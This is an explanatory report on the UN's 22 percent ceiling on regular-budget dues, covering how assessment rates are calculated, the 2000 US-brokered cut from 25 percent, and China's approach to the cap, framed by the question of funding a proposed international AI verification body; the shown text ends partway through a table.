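# The 22 percent ceiling on UN dues, and whether such a cap would protect an AI verification body paid for mainly by the United States and China

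## How does the UN divide its budget, and what does the ceiling do?

The United Nations (UN) divides the cost of its regular budget, which pays for its standing work, among its 193 member states. Every three years the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote, sets each state's percentage in a table called the scale of assessments. The percentages mostly follow national income, but poor and indebted countries get discounts, and a ceiling limits the share any one state can owe. The ceiling has been 22 percent since 2001, when it was lowered from 25 percent. It reduces the bill of only one country, the United States. China has the next-largest share, at 20.004 percent, so the two states now owe 42 percent of the budget together.

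Some other international organisations follow the UN scale, and so could an AI verification body, a proposed organisation that would check whether states keep to an agreement on advanced AI. If one were created and the United States and China paid for most of it, either could put its work at risk by withholding money, so a cap on each state's share seems a natural precaution. How much protection a cap would give depends first on how the UN's cap affects what other states pay.

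### Who pays and who decides

Article 17 of the UN Charter obliges members to bear the organisation's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". The amount a state owes under this article is called its assessed contribution. Governments can also make voluntary contributions, which they can tie to a purpose or stop at will. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, depends entirely on voluntary contributions.

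Arrears are assessed contributions that are due but unpaid. Some arrears come from governments that pay in full but late, and others come from withholding, which is deliberate non-payment. A state's withholding leverage is the concessions it can extract by withholding or threatening to withhold. That leverage depends partly on the organisation's slack, the percentage of its income it can lose before it must stop essential work. The Charter sets one penalty for arrears. Under Article 19, reproduced on the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page, a state loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears equal the contributions due from it for the preceding two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control.

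The regular budget runs for a calendar year and covers core costs, including the Secretariat, the Assembly, the Security Council, the International Court of Justice, special political missions and human rights entities (Onmanorama, 2026). The Assembly adopted the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion without a vote on 30 December 2025, according to the policy institute IISD. Peacekeeping has a separate budget, which runs from July to June and has its own assessment rates. It has been the larger of the two, at $6.1 billion for 2023–2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, a briefing for the US Congress.

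The Committee on Contributions, a technical body of 18 members, advises the UN General Assembly on the method and data for setting the scale of assessments. It meets for three or four weeks each year, usually in June. The Assembly then adopts the scale. It most recently did so on 24 December 2024 in resolution 79/249, *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which sets the rates for 2025 to 2027. The resolution reaffirms that members should share expenses "broadly according to capacity to pay" and that the Committee must work strictly from reliable, verifiable and comparable data.

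The ceiling fits poorly with both principles. The 22 percent figure is not derived from any statistic. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) treats the floor and the ceilings as decisions for the Assembly, and the Committee promised only to study them further. The statisticians therefore take the limit as given and calculate which states cover the resulting shortfall.

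### From national income to a rate

The method has stayed the same since the 2001–2003 scale. It starts from gross national income, the total income of a country's residents, which the UN Statistics Division converts into dollars at market exchange rates. The Committee substitutes another rate where the market rate would badly distort the result, as it would have for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela in the present scale. The Division then runs the calculation twice, once on average income over three years and once over six, and averages the results. Members agreed to this in 2000 as a compromise between a short base period, which tracks current capacity to pay, and a long one, which smooths out swings in income. The present scale uses base periods of 2020–2022 and 2017–2022, so a state's bill for 2027 still depends in part on its income in 2017.

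To relieve debt, the Division next subtracts 12.5 percent of total external debt from each year's income for countries below the World Bank's high-income line, on the assumption that borrowers repay over eight years. It then recalculates every state's share of the reduced world total. On the current data, this shifts only 0.766 percentage points. "Points redistributed" here means the percentage points that a relief rule or the ceiling takes off some states' rates and adds to others'. Some Committee members defend the adjustment as essential to heavily indebted countries. Others object that repayment now actually takes about 9.5 years, and that most of the relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, some of them large lenders themselves.

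The low per capita income adjustment moves far more. It gives a discount to every state whose income per head, after debt relief, is below the world average, and the discount grows with the distance from that average:

discount = 80% × (1 − state's income per head ÷ world average income per head)

The 80 percent is called the gradient. If the threshold, which is the world average income per head, were $5,000, a state with $1,000 per head would be 80 percent below it, and its share would fall by 80 percent of that, or 64 percent. The actual thresholds are $11,897 for the three-year calculation and $11,473 for the six-year one. About 130 states receive the discount, which shifts 7.897 percentage points of the scale to states above the threshold. A state whose income per head rises past the threshold therefore loses its discount and begins to pay for other states' discounts at the same time.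 For the current scale, China passed the threshold in the three-year calculation but not in the six-year one. Members of the Committee have long disagreed about how many states should get the discount. Some point out that 106 of the 133 states then receiving it were middle-income countries. Others reply that a world average is a sound measure of who is poor, and that states do leave the group as they grow.

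The UN then applies three limits. The first is a floor of 0.001 percent, which came to $31,509 for each of the smallest contributors in 2024. The second is a maximum of 0.01 percent for the least developed countries, an official UN category of 45 states, and it lowers the shares of eight of them. The third is the 22 percent ceiling. The United Nations report lists the result of every step for every member, and five members show how much the effects vary.

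| State | Share of world income (%) | After debt relief | After low per capita income adjustment | After floor and least-developed limit | After ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 25.283 | 22.000 |
| China | 18.448 | 18.354 | 19.319 | 19.374 | 20.004 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 5.568 | 6.595 | 6.614 | 6.930 |
| India | 3.153 | 3.112 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.106 |
| Bangladesh | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.169 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

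India pays about a third of what its income alone would imply, and Bangladesh about a fiftieth. Japan pays 26 percent more than its income share, and Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada and South Korea exceed their income shares by nearly the same percentage. The United States pays 12 percent less than its income share.

For 2025–2027, the ten largest contributors owe 72 percent of the regular budget, and the other 183 members owe the rest. The last column gives the 2026 peacekeeping rates, from the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024).

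| State | Share of world income (%) | Regular budget, 2025–2027 (%) | Peacekeeping, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 22.000 | 26.14 |
| China | 18.448 | 20.004 | 23.77 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 6.930 | 6.93 |
| Germany | 4.521 | 5.692 | 5.69 |
| United Kingdom | 3.170 | 3.991 | 4.74 |
| France | 3.064 | 3.858 | 4.58 |
| Italy | 2.234 | 2.813 | 2.81 |
| Canada | 2.021 | 2.543 | 2.54 |
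| South Korea | 1.865 | 2.349 | 2.35 |
| Russia | 1.911 | 2.094 | 2.49 |

The two largest payers, the United States and China, together owe 42.004 percent of the regular budget and 49.9 percent of the peacekeeping budget (their "joint share"). The Herfindahl index also measures contributor concentration, or how far a budget depends on a few payers. It is the sum of the squares of all payers' percentages. The index is 10,000 for a budget with a single payer and about 1,040 for the regular budget, with the United States and China accounting for about 884 of that.

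The 22 percent ceiling does not limit the two largest rates in the peacekeeping budget. The peacekeeping scale starts from the regular-budget rates and gives poorer states discounts of up to 90 percent. The five permanent members of the Security Council cover these discounts, and their rates all rise by the same proportion, about 19 percent in 2026. The ceiling still has an indirect effect, because the US increase is applied to a rate of 22 percent instead of 25 percent.

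### Who absorbs what the ceiling removes

In the last step, the ceiling cuts the United States' rate from 25.283 to 22 percent. The other members take on the remaining 3.283 points in proportion to their existing rates, except for states at the floor and least developed countries at their own limit. China takes on the most, 0.630 points, while Japan takes on 0.316 and Germany 0.261. Unlike the low per capita income adjustment, the ceiling also raises the rates of states whose per capita income is below the world average, including India, whose rate rises by 0.051 points. In 2024, a state at the floor paid $31,509 for its 0.001 percent share, so one full point was worth $31.5 million. The ceiling therefore shifted the equivalent of $103 million a year, including about $1.6 million to India, which are small sums by the standards of national budgets.

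In the first row of the table of steps, the US rate does not change when the richer states absorb the cost of the discounts, even though the United States is far above the income threshold. This is because the Division leaves the capped state out of that step and the two that follow, an arrangement the Committee calls "track 1". If the United States took on its part of the relief, its rate would rise well past 25 percent, the ceiling would bring it back to 22, and the surplus would be redistributed to nearly all the other members, including the poorer ones whose discounts had created it. Those poorer members would then pay for some of their own relief. Leaving the capped state out keeps that cost on the states above the threshold. The United States pays 22 percent either way.

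It does affect how to read the Committee's figures for the ceiling. Under track 1, the points redistributed by the ceiling equal the US share of world income, after debt relief, minus 22. The third column below adds the 22 back to give that share.

| Scale period | Points redistributed by the ceiling | Implied US income share (%) | Six-year base period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 8.467 | 30.467 | 1999–2004 |
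| 2010–2012 | 5.625 | 27.625 | 2002–2007 |
| 2013–2015 | 2.489 | 24.489 | 2005–2010 |
| 2016–2018 | 0.762 | 22.762 | 2008–2013 |
| 2019–2021 | 1.838 | 23.838 | 2011–2016 |
| 2022–2024 | 2.841 | 24.841 | 2014–2019 |
| 2024 update | 3.283 | 25.283 | 2017–2022 |

(The 2024 update is the calculation whose results the Assembly adopted for 2025–2027.)

The limit stayed at 22 percent throughout, but the US share of world income, measured in dollars and reported with a delay of several years, shrank by a quarter between the first row and the fourth and then partly recovered. A fixed ceiling benefits the biggest economy most when it is furthest ahead of the rest, which is also when it could most easily afford to pay. The benefit fades as other countries catch up.

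The figure of 0.762 points for 2016–2018 understates the ceiling's value to the United States, because it leaves out the relief that the country would have helped to pay for without a ceiling. In that period the low per capita income adjustment was at its largest, 10.132 points, and the states above the threshold, including the United States, had about 74 percent of world income after debt relief. A proportionate US share of the adjustment would have been some 3.1 points. By this rough arithmetic, an uncapped United States would have owed close to 26 percent, so the ceiling was worth nearly four points to it. The same reasoning gives an uncapped rate of about 28.7 percent on the current scale, using the six-year calculation, for which the Committee puts the increase for states above the threshold at 13.6 percent when all of them share the cost.

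In a budget debate in October 2025, Iraq's representative complained on behalf of the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China that the state responsible for more than half of all arrears "uniquely benefits from the maximum ceiling", according to the UN's account. Unpaid contributions then stood at $1.85 billion for the regular budget and $3.6 billion for peacekeeping.

### Two large payers under one ceiling

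When the second-largest payer is also big, capping the largest payer's rate can push the second up to the ceiling too. Suppose state A has 30 percent of all income, state B has 20 percent and everyone else has 50, with no other adjustments. A ceiling of 22 percent takes 8 points off A's rate. B and the others have 70 points between them, so B's proportionate share of the 8 is 8 × 20/70, or 2.29 points, which would raise its rate to 22.29. Because that exceeds the ceiling, B's rate is also capped at 22, and the surplus 0.29 goes to the others.

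| | Income share (%) | After A is capped | After B is capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 22.00 | 22 |
| B | 20 | 22.29 | 22 |
| All others | 50 | 55.71 | 56 |

B's income share was two points under the ceiling, and B reached it anyway, because capping A pushed it there. The general condition is short. With A at *a* percent of income and a ceiling of *c*, B hits the ceiling as soon as its own share exceeds

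*c* × (100 − *a*) ÷ (100 − *c*)

For *a* = 30 and *c* = 22, B reaches the ceiling when it has 19.74 percent of income. If A had 40 percent of income, B would reach it at 16.92 percent. The further A's share of income is above the ceiling, the smaller the share at which B reaches the ceiling too.

In the example, the joint share of A and B falls from 50 percent to 44, the most that two states can owe under a 22 percent ceiling. Of the 8 points that A no longer owes, B, the second-largest payer, takes on 2. The remaining 6 fall to the other states, whose bills rise by 12 percent.

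On the actual scale, China is in B's position. The ceiling step raised its rate from 19.374 to 20.004 percent, an increase of 3.3 percent, while the rates of Japan and Germany rose by 4.8 percent. Because the step raises rates proportionally, China's rate should have risen by about as much. The most likely explanation is that China reached the 22 percent limit in the three-year calculation, and a lower result in the six-year calculation then brought its average down to about 20 percent. The Committee does not state this, and it names only one beneficiary of the ceiling, but no other limit in the method would restrict the increase for a state of China's size.

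## Why was the US ceiling cut from 25 to 22 percent in 2000?

The UN General Assembly lowered the ceiling because the US Congress had made a lower one a condition for paying old US debts to the UN. The Helms-Biden Act, a US law of 1999, provided for the release of $926 million for arrears in three stages if the UN met a list of conditions, including that no member should owe more than 22 percent of the regular budget. Many other governments opposed the cut for most of 2000. They accepted it in late December, after a private donor offered to cover its cost for the first year.

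### The ceiling before 2000

The UN has limited its largest payer's share since its first budget in 1946, when the ceiling was 39.89 percent. Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador to the UN, testified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *A Report on the United Nations Reforms* (2001) that the United States had half the world's gross national product in 1946, so even the first ceiling left the country paying less than its share of world income. The historical annex to the United Nations (2024) report on the scale of assessments lists the later ceilings.

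| Scale period | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|
| 1946–1949 | 39.89 |
| 1950–1953 | 39.79, falling to 35.12 |
| 1954–1957 | 33.33 |
| 1958–1961 | 32.51 |
| 1962–1973 | 32.02, falling to 31.52 |
| 1974–2000 | 25.00 |
| Since 2001 | 22.00 |

Before 1974, no single reduction was much larger than two points. The cut to 25 percent that year took off 6.5 points. The Assembly had agreed to it in 1972, and Holbrooke credited it to George H. W. Bush, the future president, who was then the US ambassador to the UN.

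The ceiling then stayed at 25 percent for 27 years. In December 1997 the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee, kept it there for another three years but lowered the floor, the minimum rate paid by the smallest contributors, to 0.001 percent, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Scale of Assessments for 1998-2000; 1998-1999 Budget* (1997).

### What Congress offered, and on what terms

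Part of the US debt came from a disagreement over peacekeeping. In 1994 Congress passed a law, backed by a bipartisan group led by Senator Bob Dole, that limited US payments to 25 percent of peacekeeping costs. The limit took effect in October 1995, but the UN did not lower the US rate to match. In 2000 it still assessed the United States at 30.28 percent. The United States paid 25 percent, and the remaining 5.28 points were added to its arrears.

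According to the 1999 report *Status of U.S. Contributions and Arrears*, UN records showed total US arrears of $1,294 million on 1 January 1999. The United States refused to pay $472 million of this for legislative and policy reasons. It narrowly avoided losing its Assembly vote that day under Article 19. It had also lost its seat on the committee that reviews the UN's budget, and Holbrooke told senators that the arrears were weakening US foreign policy as a whole. Withholding hurt the United States too, which gave the State Department a reason to want a settlement.

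Congress first drafted a bill that offered $926 million in exchange for UN reforms. It failed in 1997 because the House attached restrictions on foreign family planning organisations and President Clinton threatened a veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.N. Funding, Payment of Arrears and Linkage to Reform*.

Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden revived the offer in 1999. Helms, a conservative Republican and longtime critic of the UN, chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Biden was its senior Democrat. Biden recalled in the Congressional Record (2001) that Helms had delayed Holbrooke's confirmation as ambassador until Holbrooke committed to the bill's terms.

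The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Future of U.S.–U.N. Relations* records a hearing in New York in January 2000 at which Helms explained the bill's appeal. He argued that American taxpayers resented hearing their country called a "deadbeat". In 1999 they had given the UN system more than $1.4 billion in assessed and voluntary contributions, and the US military had spent another $8.8 billion in support of UN resolutions. Voluntary gifts and military spending do not reduce what a state owes under the Charter, but they help to explain why the Senate approved the bill's terms by 98 votes to 1.

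The conditions stand in the U.S. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2000*, and the Congressional Research Service (2003) gives the cash for each stage.

| Stage | Amount | Main conditions | What the Secretary of State could waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | No UN claim to sovereignty over the United States, no UN taxes on Americans, no standing army, no interest on arrears, no external borrowing | Nothing |
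| 2 | $475 million, plus $107 million in cancelled debts | No member above 22% of the regular budget or 25% of any peacekeeping operation; a separate account for disputed US arrears | The separate account |
| 3 | $244 million | No member above 20% of the regular budget of the UN or of three UN agencies; independent inspectors general at those agencies; no budget growth during a budget period except by consensus | The 20% limit |

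The first stage mostly required the UN to continue refraining from certain actions, but two of its conditions matter for withholding. They required the UN not to charge interest on late dues or borrow to replace them, so it would have to absorb any shortfall itself by spending reserves, delaying payments or cutting work. Congress thus made its first payment conditional on the UN remaining vulnerable to non-payment. The second stage went further, because debts in its separate account would not count towards the loss of a vote under Article 19.

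The second stage is usually given as $582 million, but $107 million of that was not new money. The UN owed the United States reimbursements, and the law allowed the president to cancel up to $107 million of them if the UN cancelled the same amount of US arrears.

Congress wanted the ceiling to fall further, to 20 percent. The law set that as the target for the third stage but let the Secretary of State waive it after consulting Congress. The 22 percent limit had no waiver, so US diplomats had to obtain it. Some conservatives thought even these terms were too soft. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Hold the Line on U.N. Reform* argued that the 1999 bill would let the administration ignore two key requirements. Biden would have preferred to pay the arrears without conditions, but he judged that the Senate would never agree.

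Washington and the UN also disagreed about the size of the debt. In October 2000 the UN put US arrears at $1.6 billion, out of $2.7 billion owed by all members, according to the Global Policy Forum's *Chronology of the UN Financial Situation*. The $926 million was well short of that and also had to cover arrears to other international organisations. Biden told ambassadors at the hearing in January 2001 that he believed the United States would never pay the contested part.

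### The negotiation of 2000

Holbrooke had to win over governments that would pay more if the United States paid less. By his own count, he held more than 300 individual meetings with other ambassadors, his staff held over 500 more, and the State Department sent some 800 instructions to US embassies. He spent the first half of the year getting the peacekeeping rates onto the Assembly's agenda. Governments had not revised the peacekeeping scale since they created it in 1973, and its rules did not provide for a review.

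Resistance grew once the discussion turned to who would pay. In August, Brazil told the United States that it could not afford a larger contribution. In September, at a summit in New York, the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed that the peacekeeping scale needed adjusting. A week later, the United States indicated that it would pay more of its arrears only if it got the 22 and 25 percent limits.

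The European Union rejected the request on 2 October. Its members agreed that the scale should be revised, but only to reflect real changes in the world economy. Jean-David Levitte, the French ambassador, said on their behalf that the United States had 29 percent of the world's gross national product, so a ceiling of 25 percent was "already a great privilege". Japan also complained, because it paid 20.6 percent of the budget with just under 15 percent of world product. Holbrooke replied that the United States wanted "a more appropriate balance" and was not trying to shirk its commitments.

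European opposition hardened in December. Holbrooke summed up the European position as "We don't want to pay more so you can pay less", according to the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's transcript, *Ambassador Richard Holbrooke on U.N. Dues Assessment* (2000). The European governments also wanted the resolution to tie a lower ceiling to payment of the US arrears. Holbrooke refused any text that would bind the United States this way, arguing that it would violate the separation of powers in the US Constitution.

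Biden visited the UN on 12 December and told diplomats that the law's cut to 22 percent in the regular budget was an absolute requirement, but that he thought he could persuade the Senate to be flexible about peacekeeping. Holbrooke later said that this had helped him a great deal. Other governments could also infer from Biden's remarks that the money would probably still be released if they refused part of the peacekeeping demand. On 19 December the United States delivered $217 million in more recent overdue contributions, so the UN did not have to use peacekeeping funds to pay its regular bills that month.

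The remaining obstacle was timing. Many parliaments had already passed their budgets for 2001 on the assumption that the US rate would stay at 25 percent. Governments told Holbrooke that they could not find the extra money, even where it came to only about $1 million. About six weeks earlier, Ted Turner, the founder of the television network CNN, had offered to cover the whole difference for one year, which was $34 million, or 3 percent of the regular budget. In the last days of the talks, Holbrooke offered the money without naming the donor. With it, the Assembly could cut the ceiling from 1 January 2001 and other states would not have to pay more until 2002.

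The UN cannot accept private money for a member's dues, so Turner had to pay the US government, which would then pay the UN, according to *Reformed UN Dues Scale "a Tremendous Achievement," Holbrooke Says* (Aita, 2000). The General Assembly resolution records only a US decision to pay an extra amount equal to 3 percent of the 2001 assessments. Delegations argued fiercely over how to divide this sum, and some governments, including Canada's, gave up their shares to countries that needed the money more. For one year, the UN would still receive 25 percent of its assessments through the United States, including three percentage points paid by Turner.

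Negotiators agreed at about five in the morning on 22 December. Holbrooke thought they had finally compromised because they feared failure, since without a deal the UN would have missed its budget deadline for the first time. The Assembly adopted the new scale the next day, without a vote.

The UN General Assembly's condition on the new ceiling bound only the Assembly's own later decisions and required nothing of Congress. Members would review the position at the end of 2003 and could adjust the ceiling again, "depending on the status of contributions and arrears". This gave the European governments part of what they had wanted. The Assembly otherwise fixed the elements of the scale until 2006. According to the Global Policy Forum chronology, members agreed on the understanding that the United States would pay $582 million at once, settle its arrears by 2003 and pay its future contributions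 in full.

### Who agreed to pay more

About 18 other countries increased their contributions, according to a press count cited in *Agreement on UN Financial and Structural Reforms* (2001). They included Brazil, China, Russia, South Korea and the Persian Gulf states. Holbrooke told the Senate that, for peacekeeping alone, 29 countries had accepted increases of between 50 and 500 percent.

China's regular-budget rate rose from 0.995 percent to about 1.55 percent, and its peacekeeping rate rose by more than 60 percent, to about 1.94 percent. Holbrooke called China's support indispensable, because the Assembly decides its budgets by consensus.

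Russia's economy had shrunk, and the normal method would have cut its regular-budget rate from 1.08 to 0.64 percent, but it agreed to pay 1.2 percent. For peacekeeping, it accepted 1.5 percent instead of the 0.81 percent the method would have given it. Holbrooke told senators that the United States could not have met the law's terms if Russia had taken the reduction it was entitled to.

South Korea accepted the largest increase in dollar terms, spread over several years, and agreed to give up its whole peacekeeping discount. Brazil, which had refused in August, helped find compromises. The European Union as a whole added only 0.3 percentage points, although the rates of Britain, Denmark, Greece and Ireland went up.

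Japan, the other large beneficiary, had asked for a cut from 20.573 to 17 percent and got about 19.5. Its government could argue that parliament would not accept paying almost the same rate as the United States when Japan's economy was less than half the size. Japan had no large unpaid debt to bargain with, so its reduction shows that a big payer could also gain from the talks without withholding dues.

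### Why peacekeeping stayed above 25 percent

The peacekeeping target was harder to reach, because a lower ceiling does not reduce the surcharge that the Security Council's permanent members pay to cover poorer states' discounts. With a regular rate of 22 percent, the United States would pay 25 percent for peacekeeping only if the surcharge were 13.6 percent (25 ÷ 22 = 1.136). The Assembly set a rate of about 28.1 percent for the first half of 2001, which implies a surcharge of 28 percent. To reach the US target at once, the states with discounts would have had to give up about half of the discounts' combined value.

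Israel, Cyprus, Hungary, Slovenia, Malta and Estonia joined South Korea in agreeing to give up their whole discount. Singapore, Kuwait, Qatar, Brunei and the United Arab Emirates gave up most of theirs but insisted on keeping some. Mexico had proposed the basis for a compromise on 19 December, with nine groups of states instead of four and smaller discounts for countries with higher incomes. The Assembly phased in the changes, so the US peacekeeping rate was due to fall to 27.5 percent in the second half of 2001 and 26.5 percent in 2002. Holbrooke expected it to drop below 26 percent by 2004. In 2026 it is 26.14 percent, still above the target that Congress set in 1999.

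Congress therefore had to decide whether to release the second payment even though the UN had narrowly missed the 25 percent peacekeeping condition. Helms told Holbrooke in January 2001 that he would support changing the law to allow it. On 7 February the Foreign Relations Committee voted 18 to 0 for a bill that raised the figure to 28.15 percent, and the full Senate passed it the same day.

The bill left the 1994 limit on actual payments in place. The United States could now pay its old peacekeeping arrears, but it would run up new ones as long as its rate stayed above 25 percent. Colin Powell, the new Secretary of State, warned Biden that the new arrears would reach about $77 million in that fiscal year alone. *Holbrooke Gets High-Fives For Dues Reductions* (Lobe, 2001) reports that Holbrooke and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator, had already urged Congress to lift the limit. Helms would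 not commit to doing so. Holbrooke also said the United States would not consider paying the arrears that had built up under the limit since 1995.

In May 2001 the House of Representatives added a new condition, unrelated to budgets or management reform. It voted to pay the $582 million but to withhold the final $244 million until the United States regained its seat on the UN Human Rights Commission. The Assembly had lowered the ceiling five months earlier on the understanding that the United States would pay the $582 million at once, but Congress was still debating the payment.

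### Did the deal restore payment or reward withholding?

Supporters of the deal argued that the UN had become too dependent on one government. Biden told the Senate that other economies had grown considerably since the early 1970s and could afford to pay more. Some advocates of the UN wanted the same change for a different reason. William vanden Heuvel, a former deputy US representative to the UN, suggested in November 2000 that a smaller US contribution would reduce an "increasingly destructive" American influence and let the European Union lead on reform.

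The deal slightly reduced the UN's dependence on its largest payers. If the United States paid nothing, the UN would lose 22 percent of its regular contributions instead of 25. Japan's share also fell, by less, and the two countries' joint share dropped from 45.6 to about 41.5 percent. China has since replaced Japan as the second-largest payer, and the joint share of the top two is now 42 percent.

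The stronger argument for the deal is the money it brought in. Biden said that no other supporter of the UN had got a penny of the back dues out of Congress. The Assembly had kept the 25 percent ceiling in 1997, and a year later the US debt was about as large as before. That does not prove that keeping the ceiling prevented payment, since the quarrel over family planning had blocked the first offer for reasons unrelated to the UN's decision. But the later offer did lead to payment. By April 2003 the United States had credited $712 million towards its UN arrears, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is $30 million more than the first two stages combined.

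Critics can reply that the United States already owed this money, so it received a lasting reduction in its dues just for paying its debt. The reduction also went against the principle of capacity to pay, because the United States, with the largest economy, paid a smaller share while Russia, with a shrinking one, paid a larger share. Helms openly told the Senate that the law had "justifiably used the leverage of the United States", and that it had worked.

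The new rates reduced US bills by much more than they reduced US payments. Helms put the reduction in bills at no less than $170 million a year once the changes had fully taken effect. At that rate, the total reduction would exceed the entire $926 million in about five and a half years. But most of it was in peacekeeping, where the United States had refused since 1995 to pay more than 25 percent. Lowering the peacekeeping rate from 30 percent towards 26 therefore mainly reduced a bill that Congress was not paying. The cash saving was closer to the $34 million a year from the regular budget, and at that rate it would take 14 years to recover the $475 million in new money from the second stage.

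The bargain looks less lucrative for Washington when judged by the cash actually paid, but the critics' objection still stands. In peacekeeping, the Assembly legitimized much of the US shortfall by making it a discount and charging it to other members. Those members also gained something, because the UN could now bill the missing percentage points to states that were likely to pay them.

The deal did not secure reliable US payment in later years. The new peacekeeping arrears that Powell warned of began to build up almost at once, and by October 2025, as Iraq complained, the United States again owed more than half of all arrears. The Assembly had planned a review for the end of 2003 so that it could raise the ceiling again if the United States was still behind, but it left the ceiling at 22 percent.

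## How did China's share reach 20 percent, and could it reach the ceiling?

China owed about 1 percent of the regular budget in 2000 and owes 20.004 percent today. Most of the rise came from economic growth, but as China grew richer it also lost a discount that had once cut its bill by more than 60 percent. That loss explains most of the latest increase, from 15.254 percent in 2022–2024. China could reach the 22 percent ceiling in the next scale, for 2028–2030, although the recent weakness of its currency makes this less likely than the trend suggests.

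The table gives China's and Japan's rates for each scale period, rounded to one decimal place. If a rate changed during a period, the table shows the rate for that period's final year.

| Scale period | China (%) | Japan (%) | Joint share of the two largest payers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | 1.0 | 20.6 | 45.6 |
| 2001–2003 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 |
| 2004–2006 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 41.5 |
| 2007–2009 | 2.7 | 16.6 | 38.6 |
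| 2010–2012 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 34.5 |
| 2013–2015 | 5.1 | 10.8 | 32.8 |
| 2016–2018 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 31.7 |
| 2019–2021 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 34.0 |
| 2022–2024 | 15.3 | 8.0 | 37.3 |
| 2025–2027 | 20.0 | 6.9 | 42.0 |

China's rate rose by more than half in each of the three scales from 2013 to 2021, and in 2019 China passed Japan to become the second-largest payer. The 2025 increase was smaller in proportion, at 31 percent, but the largest in percentage points, at 4.75. That increase exceeded the United Kingdom's entire rate and was worth about $150 million a year at 2024 values.

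### Growth, currency and a vanishing discount

In 2001–2003 the threshold for the low per capita income adjustment was $4,851, and China's income per head was under $1,000. A state with an income per head of exactly $1,000 would have received a 64 percent discount, so China's was larger. Losing a 64 percent discount multiplies a bill by about 2.7. China's rate has risen thirteenfold since 2001, so by this rough estimate, growth in its share of world income accounts for the remaining factor of nearly five.

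The exchange rate helped raise China's share for part of that time, because the scale compares incomes in dollars. A dollar bought about 8.3 yuan until 2005 but only about 6.1 in early 2014, so the same income in yuan was worth about a third more in dollars.

The yuan's exchange rate did not contribute to the latest increase in China's share. According to the United Nations report on the present scale, China's output in dollars grew by 7.8 percent a year over 2017–2022, against 4.7 percent for the world. Chinese prices rose by 2.4 percent a year in both yuan and dollars, so the exchange rate cannot have moved much. Real growth was 5.3 percent a year in China and 2.6 percent in the world, which accounts for nearly all of the gap in dollar growth.

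Growth explains only about a third of the 2025 increase in China's share of UN dues. China's share of world income rose from 16.687 percent in the data for the previous scale to 18.448 percent in the data for the current one. In 2022–2024, China paid 91 percent of what its income share alone would imply. At that ratio, its rate would now be about 16.9 percent, an increase of 1.6 points. The other 3.1 points of the actual increase came from the relief rules and the ceiling.

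The ceiling accounts for less than a tenth of a point of the rise in China's rate since the previous scale. It adds 0.63 points now and added about 0.56 points then, assuming that China took its proportionate part of the 2.841 points removed from the US rate. Almost all the rest of the rise came from the low per capita income adjustment, which used to lower China's rate and now raises it.

### Crossing the income threshold

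China's average income per head is almost exactly at the threshold. The UN report lists it as $11,683, against $11,685 for the world. The world figure is the average of the three-year and six-year thresholds, and China's appears to be calculated the same way. China was above the threshold only in the three-year calculation, which covers 2020–2022, because the six-year one also includes the poorer years 2017–2019.

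A state's rate jumps at the threshold because the discount shrinks gradually, while the charge for other states' discounts applies in full at once. The charge is the same percentage for a state with an income of $12,000 per head as for one with $60,000. Because the United States is exempt, the charge raised Japan's and Germany's rates by 18 percent, more than the 13.6 percent in the Committee's example.

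The jump can be even larger between scales because the Assembly sets rates only every three years. In the previous scale, China's rate before the ceiling was about 12 percent below its income share. In the present scale, the adjustment raised its rate by 5 percent, which is the average of two calculations, one giving China a small discount and the other applying the full charge.

Other rich states gained from the change. Canada's share of world income rose by 0.6 percent between the two scales, but its assessment rate fell by 3.2 percent, and Australia's figures are almost identical. Under the previous scale, most states above the threshold paid about 30 percent more than their income shares. They now pay about 26 percent more, largely because China helps pay for the discounts.

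Some members of the Committee want to smooth the jump. One proposal is to spread the cost of the discounts over all members, as the UN did before 1979. Critics of that method objected that states just below the threshold could pay more towards the discounts than they received. Other members reply that a higher rate usually reflects real growth, and that the six-year calculation already softens the change. It softened the change for China, whose six-year result must have been about 18 percent if its three-year result reached the ceiling.

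### The outlook for 2028–2030

The Assembly is due to adopt the next scale in late 2027. If the data again lag by two years, the calculations will use average incomes for 2023–2025 and 2020–2025. China was already above the threshold for 2020–2022, the first half of the longer period, so the result depends mostly on 2023–2025.

The Committee also updates the figures between scales by dropping the earliest year and adding the newest. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions, 85th session (2–20 June 2025)* (2025) contains such an update, which covers 2018–2023 if the usual lag holds, and the 2026 update would move the data forward another year. Neither update changes what any country pays, and both include years that will have dropped out by 2027. In October 2025 the Group of 77 (2025), which speaks for developing countries, told the Assembly's budget committee that developed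 countries' rates were still falling and that "the upcoming cycle is no different". This suggests that the Group expected developing countries as a whole to pay more again, but it does not show what will happen to China's share.

The 2024 figures show roughly what China would need to reach the ceiling. The states that receive the discount had 17.354 percent of world income after debt relief, a total too small to include China. The United States had 25.283 percent. The remaining states, China among them, therefore had 57.363 percent and would share a cost of 7.897 points:

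7.897 ÷ 57.363 = 13.8%

The limit for least developed countries raises China's rate by about 0.3 percent, and redistributing the points taken off the United States raises it by another 4.4 percent. Together with the earlier steps, these make China's rate about 19 percent higher than its income share, so it would reach 22 percent if China had about 18.5 percent of world income. If China were just below the threshold in both calculations, only the limit for least developed countries and the redistribution of the United States' points would raise its rate.

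| China's share of world income after debt relief (%) | Rate if just below the threshold in both calculations (%) | Rate if above it in both (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.8 | 20.3 |
| 18 | 18.8 | 21.4 |
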